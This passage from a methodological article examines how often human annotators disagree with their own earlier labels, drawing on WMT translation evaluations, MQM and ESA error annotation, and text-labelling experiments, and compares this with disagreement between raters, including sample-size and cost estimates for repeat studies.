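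A small order effect barely changes the reversal rate if it is the same on every pair. If the lean toward the second response in *HelpSteer2-Preference* were a position bias of 5.1 points on every pair, swapping the order of the responses in the repeat would add only about 0.3 points to the reversal rate. If the same lean came entirely from one pair in 20 on which raters always chose the second response, swapping would add about 5 points.

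The square also doesn't show which side the rater favors. To find out, the team can take the share of swapped repeats on which the rater chose the left side both times and subtract the share on which the rater chose the right side both times. The difference estimates the average of $a-b$. For the rater above, it is $0.45 - 0.05 = 0.40$, a strong preference for the left.

If both raters saw the same layout when they made the original labels, the rate to subtract from between-rater disagreement is the unswapped rate. If the software shuffled the sides separately for each rater, it is the average of the swapped and unswapped rates, because half of the comparisons between raters involve different layouts.

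Some teams may find that order effects and other kinds of instability matter little. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation of chatbots, duplicated a random 10% of comparisons with the options flipped. Human verdicts stayed the same on more than 90% of the duplicates on average.

### What to hide and what to record

Raters should not see their earlier choices or know which pairs are repeats. If they know, they may try to remember what they chose or take more care than usual, and either would make them look more consistent than they are. Repeats should appear at random positions among new pairs, in the same interface and under the same time pressure.

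For every judgment, the team should record the rater, the pair, which side each response appeared on, the exact label, the time and the version of the instructions. It can then calculate the time between repeats, separate swapped from unswapped repeats, and check whether reversals cluster in a few raters or at the end of long sessions.

The team needs to set a rule for ties in advance. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), a study of AI judges, separates three cases: the judge switches from one response to the other, changes between a tie and a preference, or gives a tie both times. Suppose a rater labels 100 pairs twice, choosing the same response both times on 60, answering "about the same" both times on 10 and only once on 18, and switching responses on 12. The reversal rate is 12%, but 30% of labels changed, and if the team drops every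 pair with a tie, the reversal rate becomes 12 out of 72, or 17%. Any of these figures can be useful, but the team must treat ties the same way when it calculates agreement between raters. For the three-label decomposition, the right figure is 30%.

### How many repeats

If each repeat is independent, the 95% margin of error for a self-agreement rate $p$ measured on $n$ repeats is approximately

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

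The 75 repeats and 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* give a margin of about ±11 points, which is too wide for most decisions. If raters in such a study disagreed with each other on 40% of pairs, the estimated stable part of that disagreement would be 8 points, with a range from −3 to 19. The result would be consistent both with no stable disagreement for better instructions to fix and with almost half of the disagreement being stable.

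The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a margin of ±3 points requires about 930 repeats. If these are split into 465 swapped and 465 unswapped repeats, the margin on the difference between the two rates is about ±6 points. Counting left and right choices on the swapped repeats is a better test for a general lean towards one side, since 465 pairs can reveal an average lean of about 5 points.

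The formula is too optimistic when a few raters supply many repeats each, because some people are more consistent than others. If true self-agreement varies across the pool with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margins become:

| Repeats | Raters | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 10 | ±12 points |
| 930 | 10 | ±7 points |
| 930 | 93 | ±3.6 points |
| 1,310 | 131 | ±3 points |

With only ten raters, even an unlimited number of repeats would leave a margin of about ±6 points. Raters may differ less than this assumes. The standard deviation across the 16 people in Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment was 4.3 points, which would give ±4 points for 930 repeats from ten raters. In either case, a few repeats from each of many raters are better than many repeats from each of a few. If the team only wants to know about the ten people it employs, the simple formula is adequate.

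When several raters repeat the same pair, their repeats are not independent. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* accounts for this by bootstrapping. It redrew its set of texts at random 10,000 times, keeping all the labels for each text together, and recalculated agreement each time. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty in the agreement figure. A study with few raters should redraw the raters as well.

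The cost of a repeat study is modest. Feng and colleagues' evaluators averaged 7.3 minutes per comparison on the easier pairs and 10.4 minutes on the harder ones. At that pace, 930 repeats would take 113 to 161 hours. At the $14 an hour that participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* received, that would cost about $1,600 to $2,300. Expert raters and vendor fees could multiply this several times, but it would still be a small part of a $500,000 labelling contract.

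### A worked design

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, built a small repeat study into a larger one. Eight annotators rated how similar two chatbot responses were, on a scale from 1 to 5. They first rated overall similarity, and a day later they rated the same pairs separately for meaning and for form. Each annotator saw 41 or 42 items per round:

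- 33 or 34 main pairs, with three annotators rating each pair.
- Three repeats of the annotator's own main pairs, with the order reversed and at least 12 other items in between.
- Two catch pairs, with the same response on both sides, to check attention.
- Three pairs with similar formatting but different content, to test whether appearance inflated the ratings.

The researchers spread the extra items through the session and always put ordinary pairs first and last. The catch pairs received the maximum score 46 of 48 times and a 4 the other two times. Carelessness therefore probably explains little of the inconsistency on the repeats.

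| Rating | Same score on repeat | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 (67%) | 0.33 points |
| Form | 18 of 24 (75%) | 0.25 points |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 (79%) | 0.21 points |

No score changed by more than one point on repeat, and Qiu and colleagues conclude that the annotators were highly stable. But with 24 repeats, the margin of error on each percentage is 16 to 19 percentage points, so the data cannot show that people judge meaning more consistently than form. The two rounds took about an hour in total, so annotators could rate 12 items in roughly ten minutes and may have remembered some of their earlier scores. The paper also reports agreement between annotators as Krippendorff's alpha and as the share of ratings within one point, but neither can be compared with an exact-match rate to find the stable part.

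A team collecting preference labels could copy most of this design, with far more repeats and a longer gap before each one. It would also need some repeats that show the two responses in their original order, because order can affect which one a rater prefers, even though it doesn't change how similar they are.

The catch pairs would also need to change. When a rater has to choose between two identical responses, the pair reveals a habit of choosing one side, but it cannot test attention because neither answer is wrong. For an attention check, one response should be obviously bad, such as an answer to a different question.

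### Transitivity checks and near-duplicates

Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, argues against repeating items. Repeats take time and money, and the extra work makes raters more tired, distracted and careless. Amidei proposes looking instead for contradictions in the labels a rater has already given. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A, no single ranking fits all three choices.

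Placing repeats at random points in the job mostly solves the problem of rater fatigue, which is a reasonable concern when all the repeats come at the end of a session. The floor should still include the instability that real working conditions cause, since tired raters also produce some of the original labels.

Transitivity checks also have a high chance level. A rater who flips a coin for each of the three choices avoids a cycle 75% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. Amidei therefore considers the method unsuitable when raters must pick a winner. If raters can declare ties, 13 of the 27 outcomes are consistent, which lowers the chance level to 48%.

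Under simple assumptions, the number of cycles does reveal the reversal rate. Suppose a rater has a firm ranking of three responses but picks the lower-ranked one with probability $e$ in each comparison. A cycle appears with probability

$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

which is exactly half of the self-disagreement rate, $2e(1-e)$. At $e = 0.2$, 16% of triples form cycles and the rater would reverse 32% of repeated labels.

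Real raters probably make fewer errors when the responses differ more in quality, and the shortcut then fails. If $e$ is 0.3 for the two close comparisons and 0.1 for the comparison between best and worst, 13% of triples form cycles. The shortcut doubles this to estimate self-disagreement at 26%, but the true average over the three comparisons is 34%.

Cycles can also come from stable preferences. A rater might choose A over B for accuracy, B over C for tone, and C over A for brevity every time. Amidei acknowledges that the method is less suited to broad criteria such as overall quality, which is what most preference labels measure. The method can also miss unstable preferences, because a rater whose whole ranking changes from one week to the next may never produce a cycle within a session.

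A transitivity check also requires one rater to compare at least three responses to the same prompt in separate pairs. Rankings like those OpenAI collected for InstructGPT cannot contain cycles, however unstable the raters are. If different people judge the three pairs, a cycle can appear even when each person's ranking is consistent. Transitivity checks are an inexpensive way to spot raters who answer at random, but they give a poor estimate of the floor.

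Near-duplicates are closer to real repeats. A dataset may already contain two almost identical pairs that the same person judged. Researchers have used such cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. A team can also create near-duplicates by rewording a prompt slightly, which makes the repeat harder for the rater to recognise.

Small differences between near-duplicates can change a rater's preference, which raises the reversal rate just as drift between rounds does. Near-duplicates therefore tend to overstate instability, unless raters recognise them and copy their earlier answers. A team can measure the excess by including some exact repeats and comparing the two reversal rates.

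## Repeat judgments in machine translation evaluation

Machine translation has the longest record of repeat judgments because its main contest, WMT, bases its official results on human verdicts rather than automatic scores. Research groups have entered their systems in this yearly contest since 2006. The organisers had reason to check how reliable the verdicts were, and in 2007 they began showing some items to the same judge twice.

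For most of the following decade, the organisers used a task that resembles preference labelling. A judge saw a source sentence, a human reference translation and the output of up to five systems, and ranked the outputs from best to worst, with ties allowed. The organisers split each ranking of five into ten pairwise comparisons, each of which either favoured one output or was a tie. Unlike most raters of chatbot responses, the judges had a reference to check against, which may have made their choices more consistent.

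### The record from 2007 to 2014

*(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) describes the 2007 campaign, in which more than 100 people did a total of 330 hours of judging. The software repeated 10% of items for each judge and drew 40% from a pool shared by all judges. The 2008 campaign, described in *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2008), used the same design.

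| Year | Judges | Expected agreement | Self-agreement (kappa) | Between-rater agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | All | Fixed at 1/3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| 2008 | All | Fixed at 1/3 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 2010 | Experts | Fixed at 1/3 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 2010 | Paid crowdworkers | Fixed at 1/3 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 2011 | All | From the labels | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 2012 | All | From the labels | 0.41 | 0.33 |
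| 2013 | Researchers | From the labels | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 2013 | Paid crowdworkers | From the labels | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 2014 | Researchers | From the labels | 0.52 | 0.37 |

The crowdworker figures for 2010 come from Koehn's talk *WMT10 Shared Tasks* (2010). The figures from 2011 onwards come from *Findings of the 2013 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2013) and *Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2014). They are averages over language pairs, excluding Spanish, which the 2014 contest dropped.

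The number of repeats behind each kappa is hard to establish. In 2007 the judges ranked 17,820 translations, or roughly 3,560 screens of five. If a tenth of the screens were repeats, there were about 360 of them. Each screen gives ten comparisons, but these are not independent because they come from one ranking. Cautiously counting each screen as a single observation gives a margin of error on self-agreement of about ±4.5 percentage points. With that margin, chance could explain the drop in raw self-agreement from 74.9% in 2007 to 69.1% in 2008.

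Self-agreement fell further between 2011 and 2012, from 0.58 to 0.41. Through 2011, the organisers included the human reference translation among the system outputs, and judges easily agree that a human translation is better. Bojar and colleagues suggest that this inflated the 2011 scores. It probably did, but removing the references from the 2010 data lowers the self-agreement kappa by only about 0.03. The 2012 data were also sparse. The published self-agreement for Spanish–English is a perfect 1.000, which Bojar and colleagues attribute to "very little data".

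Consistency depended heavily on who did the judging. In 2013 the organisers planted comparisons on which researchers strongly agreed, and rejected the work of crowdworkers who failed more than half of them. The remaining crowdworkers were still less consistent than the researchers. For Russian–English, raising the pass mark from 50% to 80% lifted between-rater kappa among crowdworkers from 0.234 to 0.395, although it fell to 0.336 at 90%, where only 849 comparisons remained.

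The instructions to judges hardly changed between 2007 and 2014. The 2007 instructions were a single sentence telling judges to rank the translations from best to worst, with ties allowed. In 2008 Callison-Burch and colleagues suggested refining them to improve agreement, but the 2014 judges received much the same short instruction. The results therefore show how consistent judges are with minimal guidance, but not whether fuller guidance would have made them more consistent.

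### Checking a common summary

Lommel, Popović and Burchardt state in *Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation* that, in WMT evaluations up to 2013, between-rater kappa "did not exceed 0.40" and self-agreement did not exceed 0.65. The tables in the 2013 findings they cite only partly support this.

The figure for self-agreement is nearly right. The highest value in 2013 was 0.649, for English–German. French–English reached 0.673 in 2011, and the only higher value in the tables is the perfect score for Spanish–English in 2012.

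The figure of 0.40 for between-rater agreement is too low to be a maximum. Agreement reached 0.494 for Spanish–English in 2011, and agreement among the researchers exceeded 0.40 on seven of ten language pairs in 2013. Lommel and colleagues list a WMT score of 0.49 in their own table. The highest three-year average in that table is 0.40, which may be where the figure came from. It is fair to use 0.40 for agreement between raters in a typical good year, but the matching figure for self-agreement is then 0.5 to 0.6 rather than 0.65.

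### How much of the disagreement the floor explains

Between-rater disagreement equals average self-disagreement plus a stable part, provided the two rates are comparable. The 2007 and 2008 reports give raw percentages, so the subtraction is straightforward. For 2010, the raw agreement can be recovered from kappa because expected agreement was fixed at one third:

$$P_o = \kappa(1-P_e) + P_e$$

For example, the experts' self-agreement kappa without references was 0.601, which corresponds to raw self-agreement of $0.601 \times 2/3 + 1/3 = 73.4\%$.

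| Campaign and task | Self-disagreement (floor) | Between-rater disagreement | Stable part | Floor as share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, fluency score from 1 to 5 | 37.0% | 60.0% | 23.0 points | 62% |
| 2007, sentence ranking | 25.1% | 41.8% | 16.7 points | 60% |
| 2007, phrase ranking | 17.5% | 30.7% | 13.2 points | 57% |
| 2008, sentence ranking | 30.9% | 42.2% | 11.3 points | 73% |
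| 2008, phrase ranking | 17.5% | 32.9% | 15.4 points | 53% |
| 2008, phrase acceptable or not | 7.2% | 17.9% | 10.7 points | 40% |
| 2010, sentence ranking, experts | 26.6% | 37.4% | 10.8 points | 71% |
| 2010, sentence ranking, crowdworkers | 46.2% | 55.9% | 9.7 points | 83% |

In the three campaigns, 60% to 73% of the disagreement between non-crowdworker judges ranking whole sentences comes from judges being inconsistent with themselves. If better instructions in 2008 had removed every stable difference between judges without making each judge more consistent, two judges would still have disagreed on about 31% of comparisons, down from 42%.

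These floors may be too low, because judges who saw a screen again in the same sitting may have remembered their ranking. The 2007 and 2008 reports do not give the time between the two judgments. The repeated items and the shared pool were also separate samples, so the two rates come from similar but not identical items.

The crowdworkers in 2010 disagreed with each other far more than the experts did, but nearly all of the extra disagreement came from crowdworkers being inconsistent in their own repeat judgments. The amount of stable disagreement was about the same in both groups. A team that saw only the between-rater figures might have concluded that the crowdworkers understood "best" in conflicting ways.

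The 2008 results show a similar pattern across tasks. Judging whether a short phrase was an acceptable translation had a stable part of 10.7 points, close to the 11.3 points for ranking whole sentences, but its floor was less than a quarter as high. Part of the difference in floors comes from the design of the phrase task. It had two outcomes instead of three, and the researchers dropped every "Not sure" answer, which judges chose for 5% to 12.5% of phrases depending on the language pair and test set. They had also selected phrases that software could align easily. Callison-Burch and colleagues still wondered whether sentence ranking was too complex, because a judge has to weigh many aspects of each translation at once. They kept it because the phrase judgments were a poor substitute, with an average correlation of only 0.51 with the sentence rankings.

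Judges who scored fluency in 2007 received no guidance on what separated one level from the next, and the organisers suspected that many had invented their own rules of thumb. When the organisers kept only the order of the scores and ignored their size, between-rater disagreement fell from 60% to 48% and self-disagreement from 37% to 31%. The stable part, which is the gap between the two, fell from 23 to 17 points. A drop like this would be expected if some judges were consistently more generous than others, but reducing five levels to three outcomes would lower disagreement anyway.

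For 2011 to 2014 the floor cannot be read off, because the published tables contain only kappas and omit the expected agreement needed to convert them. There is a partial way round this. Since $1-\kappa = (1-P_o)/(1-P_e)$, expected agreement cancels when it is the same for both kappas, and the floor's share of the disagreement is

$$\frac{1-\kappa_{\text{self}}}{1-\kappa_{\text{between}}}$$

For 2014 this gives about 76%, close to the earlier sentence-ranking results. But the organisers estimated expected agreement from the labels, and it may have differed between the repeated and shared items. The 2014 kappas are also averages over ten language pairs, so the 76% is only a plausibility check.

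Pooling languages can hide large differences. In the 2010 expert data, this time with the references included, English–German judges disagreed with themselves on 29% of comparisons and with each other on 33%, so instability explains about nine-tenths of their disagreement. For French–English, the rates were 19% and 37%, so instability explains about half. Each language pair had perhaps 80 to 140 repeated screens, so some of the difference between the two pairs is probably due to chance.

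### The 2011 critique of the ranking task

The most thorough criticism of these rankings is *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011), which reanalysed the 2010 data with a focus on English–Czech. In one example, two systems had translated "It's not completely ideal" into the same Czech sentence. Although a tie was available both times, the same annotator ranked the two copies 2 and 5 on one occasion and 5 and 4 on another, reversing the preference.

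Such cases suggest that the format produced some of the instability. An annotator placing five similar sentences on a five-point scale can lose track of which ones match. Agreement between raters was also reasonably high only for source sentences of up to ten words, while the median sentence had twenty. Bojar and colleagues recommended showing fewer translations at a time, at least for long sentences, or splitting those sentences into shorter segments.

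They also objected to the chance correction. With three outcomes, the organisers had assumed that a random clicker would declare a tie a third of the time. But someone who picks ranks at random from five gives two translations the same rank only a fifth of the time, which puts expected agreement at

$$0.2^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.36$$

The annotators declared ties in 16.8% of comparisons, which raises expected agreement to 0.374. This lowers between-rater kappa from 0.487 to 0.454 and self-agreement kappa from 0.633 to 0.609. By 2013 the organisers were estimating expected agreement from the labels in this way. The choice of estimate does not affect the floor, which depends only on the raw percentages.

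To test whether a simpler format would improve agreement, Bojar and colleagues took 63 sentences translated by two of the Czech systems and asked a main author of each system to compare the outputs blind. Each annotator could prefer one translation, call both fine or call both wrong. The two authors agreed on only 35 of the 63 sentences (56%). The less demanding author accepted at least one translation in 15 cases where the other rejected both. Four more people then judged the same sentences, and all six agreed on just 24% of them.

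The researchers concluded that "different annotators simply have different preferences". The difference in strictness supports this conclusion, since it looks like a lasting trait. But nobody judged the 63 sentences twice, so we cannot tell how much of the disagreement was lasting. In the main 2010 data, experts changed about 27% of their own comparisons when they repeated them, and there is no reason to think that the six annotators would not have changed some of theirs.

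At least one of the disputes had an identifiable cause. In the English source sentence, a company called FCC had awarded a tunnel contract, but in the Czech reference FCC had received it. Both systems followed the source. Three of the six annotators called both translations fine because they matched the source, and three called both wrong because they contradicted the reference. An instruction about which text takes priority might well have settled that disagreement, but it would not have helped with the annotator who ranked identical sentences differently.

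### Marking errors instead of ranking

In 2017 WMT replaced ranking with Direct Assessment, in which a judge scores one translation at a time from 0 to 100. Later campaigns added Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a more detailed method in which an expert highlights each error in a translation, assigns it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and marks it as minor or major. A formula converts these marks into a score, typically deducting one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

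Detailed error categories do not guarantee agreement. In an early MQM trial by Lommel and colleagues, professional translators annotated 150 sentences per language pair after receiving written guidelines and a training webinar. Their average between-rater kappa, calculated word by word, was 0.30. Often they had noticed the same problem but marked it differently. Where a Spanish translation had *había sido* ("had been") instead of *había ido* ("had gone"), one annotator highlighted only the wrong word and another highlighted the whole verb. No annotator judged the same sentence twice, so the trial cannot show how much of the disagreement came from raters' inconsistency with themselves.

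Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Error Span Annotation (ESA), in a paper of the same name. The annotator highlights errors and marks each as minor or major, without categorizing them, and then scores the whole passage from 0 to 100. Finding the errors first is meant to make the score better informed.

Kocmi and colleagues tested both methods on English–German translations from 13 sources, one of them human. Two months later, they asked the same annotators to go through the same documents in the same order. This gap is much longer than the gap in most repeat studies of language annotation, so memory should have had little effect.

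| Measure | ESA, same annotators | ESA, two groups | MQM, same annotators | MQM, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of scores (Kendall) | 0.149 | 0.254 | 0.207 | 0.116 |
| Linear correlation of scores (Pearson) | 0.403 | 0.482 | 0.189 | 0.281 |
| Passages with an error marked both times (recall) | 69.6% | 66.6% | 61.9% | 40.1% |

The paper's text and tables conflict in two places. Kocmi and colleagues write that ESA did better than MQM on every measure, but one table shows that annotators using MQM had a higher rank correlation with their own earlier scores. The caption of a separate table, on how often error marks overlapped, attributes the results to ESA, while the text attributes them to MQM. The text must be correct, because the table breaks the results down by error category, which ESA does not record.

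In that table, annotators' marks overlapped with their own earlier marks in only 29.3% of cases, even when a single shared character counted as an overlap. Requiring the same severity and category reduced the figure to 11.6%. Overlap between two groups of annotators was higher, at 50.2%. However, the comparison group was the original WMT campaign, whose annotators had marked 3.37 errors per passage, compared with 0.53 in the new MQM run, and marking more errors produces more overlap by chance.

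ESA scores also correlated less strongly within annotators than between groups, by both measures. This need not violate the limit that self-agreement sets, because the comparison is uneven. The two ESA groups were eight bilingual annotators and ten translators from another vendor, and the second group marked more than twice as many errors. If only the first group did the repeat, its reliability of 0.403 is compatible with a between-group correlation of 0.482 as long as the second group's reliability was at least $0.482^2/0.403 = 0.58$. The annotators' standards could also have drifted during the two-month gap, which the between-group comparison did not include.

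None of these figures can be used to calculate a floor, because correlations don't measure how often labels are identical, and the recall figures leave out passages that an annotator found faultless both times. ESA annotators marked an error in the same passage again only slightly more often than a second group did (69.6% against 66.6%), which would be consistent with instability playing a large role.

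Annotators may contradict their own earlier judgments partly because they miss errors. As an attention check, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words. Annotators using ESA highlighted these words only 56% of the time and those using MQM 76%, although ESA annotators usually gave the damaged passage a lower score. If annotators miss errors this obvious, they presumably also miss subtle ones, and different ones on different days.

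### Reviewing one's own marks

A second review can catch errors an annotator missed. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) let professional translators delete, change or add to existing MQM marks. Three translators first annotated each document from scratch. One then reviewed their own marks, and the other two reviewed each other's. The researchers did not tell the translators whose marks they were seeing.

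| What happened to the earlier marks | Own marks, Chinese–English | Own marks, English–German | Another person's, Chinese–English | Another person's, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 81.3% | 83.4% | 61.9% | 67.3% |
| Changed | 7.8% | 6.4% | 12.8% | 11.7% |
| Deleted | 10.9% | 10.2% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| New marks, relative to the original number | 30.1% | 41.0% | 59.2% | 54.6% |

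Translators who reviewed their own work added about three to four times as many marks as they deleted. They seldom decided that an earlier mark was wrong, but they often found something they had missed.

Annotators also agreed more with each other after the review. Riley and colleagues measured how often two annotators' scores put two translations of a sentence in the same order. When one annotator's reviewed marks replaced their first attempt, agreement with the other two annotators' first attempts rose by about 1 point for Chinese–English and by 2 to 4 points for English–German. When both sides had reviewed marks, agreement was 3 to 4 points higher than at first for Chinese–English and 7 to 9 points higher for English–German. The annotators being compared never saw each other's marks, so copying cannot explain the increase. The guidelines did not change between rounds either, so the improvement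 came from spending more effort on the same task.

A translator who sees an existing mark only has to accept it, but in an independent repeat they would have to find the error again, so the 81% to 83% is not a measure of self-agreement. In the two-month MQM repeat, annotators' marks overlapped less than a third of the time, which suggests how large the difference could be, although the annotators and measures were different.

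Riley and colleagues also tested directly whether existing marks sway the reviewer. In one document per language pair, they planted false major errors on words that none of the three original annotators had marked. The reviewers left 12.8% of the false marks unchanged for Chinese–English and 24.8% for English–German. One English–German translator kept 78.8% of them. A rater who accepts marks this readily will look very consistent when reviewing their own.

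Every repeat judgment in the study started from earlier marks, so the study does not measure how often translators disagree with themselves. That leaves no rate to subtract from the disagreement between translators, and no lower limit for that disagreement.

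## Repeat judgments in text labelling, and the share of disagreement they explain

Outside machine translation, few people who collect labels ask a rater to judge the same text twice. Very few people interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reported measuring self-agreement, and one said, "I don't know that that's ever been done." The experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues provides the most useful figures because it measured both self-agreement and between-rater agreement with the same people on the same items.

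### Four tasks, two weeks apart

The 16 crowdworkers in this experiment all lived in the United States, spoke English as their first language and had a perfect approval record on the recruitment platform Prolific. They labelled 50 items from each of four existing datasets, then relabelled them two weeks later. Two of the tasks are usually considered subjective: deciding whether a text is offensive, and whether its sentiment is positive, negative or objective. The other two are usually considered objective. In textual entailment, the rater decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In anaphora resolution, the rater decides whether an expression refers to something, as "it" does in "I dropped it" but not in "it is raining".

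The first two columns of figures below are published results. The last two are calculated from the decomposition, in which between-rater disagreement equals average self-disagreement (the floor) plus a stable part.

| Task | Self-agreement | Between-rater agreement | Stable part | Floor as share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% | 6.1 points | 81% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% | 5.6 points | 85% |
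| Textual entailment | 72.6% | 58.6% | 14.0 points | 66% |
| Anaphora | 80.5% | 76.2% | 4.3 points | 82% |
| All four | 74.2% | 66.7% | 7.5 points | 77% |

Overall, raters disagreed with each other on 33.3% of judgments and with themselves on 25.8%, so inconsistency within raters accounts for about 77% of the disagreement between them. If the raters had no stable differences but were just as inconsistent, agreement would have risen from 67% to only 74%.

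Abercrombie and colleagues expected the two social tasks to be more subjective than the two linguistic ones, but the results did not confirm this. Offensive language (social) and anaphora (linguistic) scored higher on both measures than sentiment (social) and entailment (linguistic). The stable part of the disagreement was largest for entailment, a supposedly objective task, where it was more than twice as large as for sentiment.

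The paper's appendix gives kappas that average 0.23 for self-agreement and 0.04 between raters. Both are averages over single items. If expected agreement on an item is calculated from how the raters split on that item, two raters drawn at random will agree about as often as chance predicts, so the kappa between raters will be close to zero however good the data are. Applying the ratio used earlier for the 2014 translation contest to these kappas gives $(1-0.23)/(1-0.04)$, or 80%. This is close to the 77%, but it comes from the same labels, so it isn't independent evidence.

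### How far to trust the 77%

Abercrombie and colleagues picked items on which the original annotators of each dataset had disagreed. The crowdworkers who later repeated their labels were different people, so their labels did not affect the selection. Both rates also come from the same items, so the subtraction is valid for these 200, but it may not hold for ordinary items. The floor's share of disagreement would be lower in the full datasets if the selection mostly picked up texts that leave everyone undecided, and higher if it mostly picked up texts on which people hold firm and opposite views.

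The sample is also small. The overall stable part is 7.5 points, with a margin of error of up to about ±3.5 points based on the published spread across items, so the floor's share could be from about two-thirds to nearly nine-tenths. This margin does not include the added uncertainty from having only 16 raters. For a single task with 50 items, the margin could be twice as large, so chance could explain why entailment has a larger stable part than the other tasks.

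Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that some of the inconsistency may come from inattention, but a few careless raters cannot account for most of it. Someone who picked labels at random would match their earlier answers about 42% of the time across the four tasks, while the raters' own figures ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%. Each rater repeated 200 items, so sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points between raters, compared with the observed 4.3. The raters were therefore inconsistent to a similar degree, though all of them may still have lost attention now and then. A team with better-paid or better-trained raters might find less inconsistency.

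Finally, the experiment used a single gap of two weeks, and self-agreement can change with the length of the gap.

### The two-by-two scheme

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two scores to diagnose why raters disagree about an item. They divided the 200 items into four cells, shown here with the share in each.

| | Low between-rater agreement | High between-rater agreement |
|---|---|---|
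| **High self-agreement** | Subjective: raters hold different but valid views (14.5%) | Straightforward item, good data (40.0%) |
| **Low self-agreement** | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor labelling (36.5%) | Systematic errors, or values that changed between rounds (9.0%) |

If the diagnosis were right, a team could leave subjective items alone and focus on clarifying ambiguous ones. Nearly half of the entailment and sentiment items were in the ambiguous cell, compared with 22% of the anaphora items. Entailment also had the largest share of subjective items (20%), just ahead of offensive language (18%).

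The validation test described earlier did not support the scheme (p = 0.26), but the test was weak and the item scores were noisy. With 16 repeat judgments per item, sampling error accounts for roughly two-fifths of the variance in self-agreement across items. Many items were therefore probably assigned to the wrong cell by chance, which would have made even a correct scheme hard to validate.

The cells also obscure mixed cases, where some disagreement is stable and some comes from raters reversing themselves. Suppose half of the raters call a text offensive on 80% of occasions and the other half on 20%. Self-agreement is 68% and between-rater agreement is 50%, both fairly low, so the scheme would probably classify the text as ambiguous. Yet 18 of the 50 percentage points of disagreement are stable, because the two groups lean in opposite directions. A team can calculate the stable part by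 subtracting between-rater agreement from self-agreement, and can do this for a whole dataset, where the sampling error is much smaller than for one item.

### Other repeat studies

An earlier hate-speech study by Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, which used the same recruitment platform and a similar time gap, found mean self-agreement of 74.5%. Abercrombie and colleagues call this remarkably similar to the 74.2% in their later study. This suggests that the overall level was not a fluke of one group of 16 people, but it does not give a second estimate of the floor's share of disagreement, which would require the matching between-rater rate.

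Sanders, Kriz and colleagues (2022), in *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, report how closely annotators agreed with themselves and with each other on an image task. They chose unclear frames from online videos, and annotators rated from 0% to 100% how confident they were that a frame came from, say, a wedding. Five months later, five of the most active annotators each rated 60 of their images again. The rank correlation between their old and new scores averaged 0.788, and the correlation between different annotators was 0.673.

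Correlations don't count matching labels, but a version of the decomposition still applies. If we convert each person's scores to ranks and standardise them, half of the average squared difference between two sets of ranks equals one minus their correlation. The floor's share of the squared difference is then

$$\frac{1-0.788}{1-0.673} = \frac{0.212}{0.327} \approx 65\%$$

Sampling error from the choice of images alone could put the share anywhere from about half to three-quarters. The two correlations also come from different groups, since the between-rater figure covers all the annotators. Sanders and colleagues describe the same idea as the floor without a formula, attributing some of the variance between annotators to variation that "would occur even if the two annotators were exactly the same".

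They suggest that the remaining differences come from where people look in an image, what background knowledge they have and how they turn uncertainty into a number. Only some of these are likely to be stable. A person's knowledge of wedding customs will not change much in five months, but the part of a cluttered photograph they notice might change from one viewing to the next, and that change would add to the floor.

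*How Annotation Trains Annotators* covers a harder labelling task. Its 25 annotators read dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and marked which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, the person used. Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch. The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, giving partial credit when two sets of techniques overlap.

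| Annotators | Self-agreement (alpha) | Between-rater, first round | Between-rater, second round | Approximate floor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists and communication experts | 0.514 | 0.383 | 0.405 | 80% |
| Adolescents, parents and teachers | 0.394 | 0.290 | 0.286 | 85% |
| All | 0.442 | 0.319 | 0.327 | 82% |

The last column uses the same ratio as before, but with alphas instead of kappas and with the two between-rater figures averaged. It assumes that expected disagreement was similar within and between annotators, so the shares are rough. They are probably also too high, because the annotators were learning. After a question-and-answer session that followed the first round, use of the label "Labeling" rose by 46% and use of "Liking" fell by 25%. The most common substitution was from "Liking" to "Labeling", and random reversals would not produce such a one-sided change.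 The annotators became more confident and faster, but agreement between them hardly changed.

The kind of judgment also mattered. Annotators kept 75% of their labels for "Door-in-the-face", a technique the researchers describe as having clear behavioural markers, but only 41% of their labels for "Liking". Rios, Fischer and Ebling (2026) found a similar contrast in *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* Audio description tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. Two professionals, one for Italian and one for German, rated human-written and AI-generated scripts from one to five stars and tagged errors from a list of 24 types.

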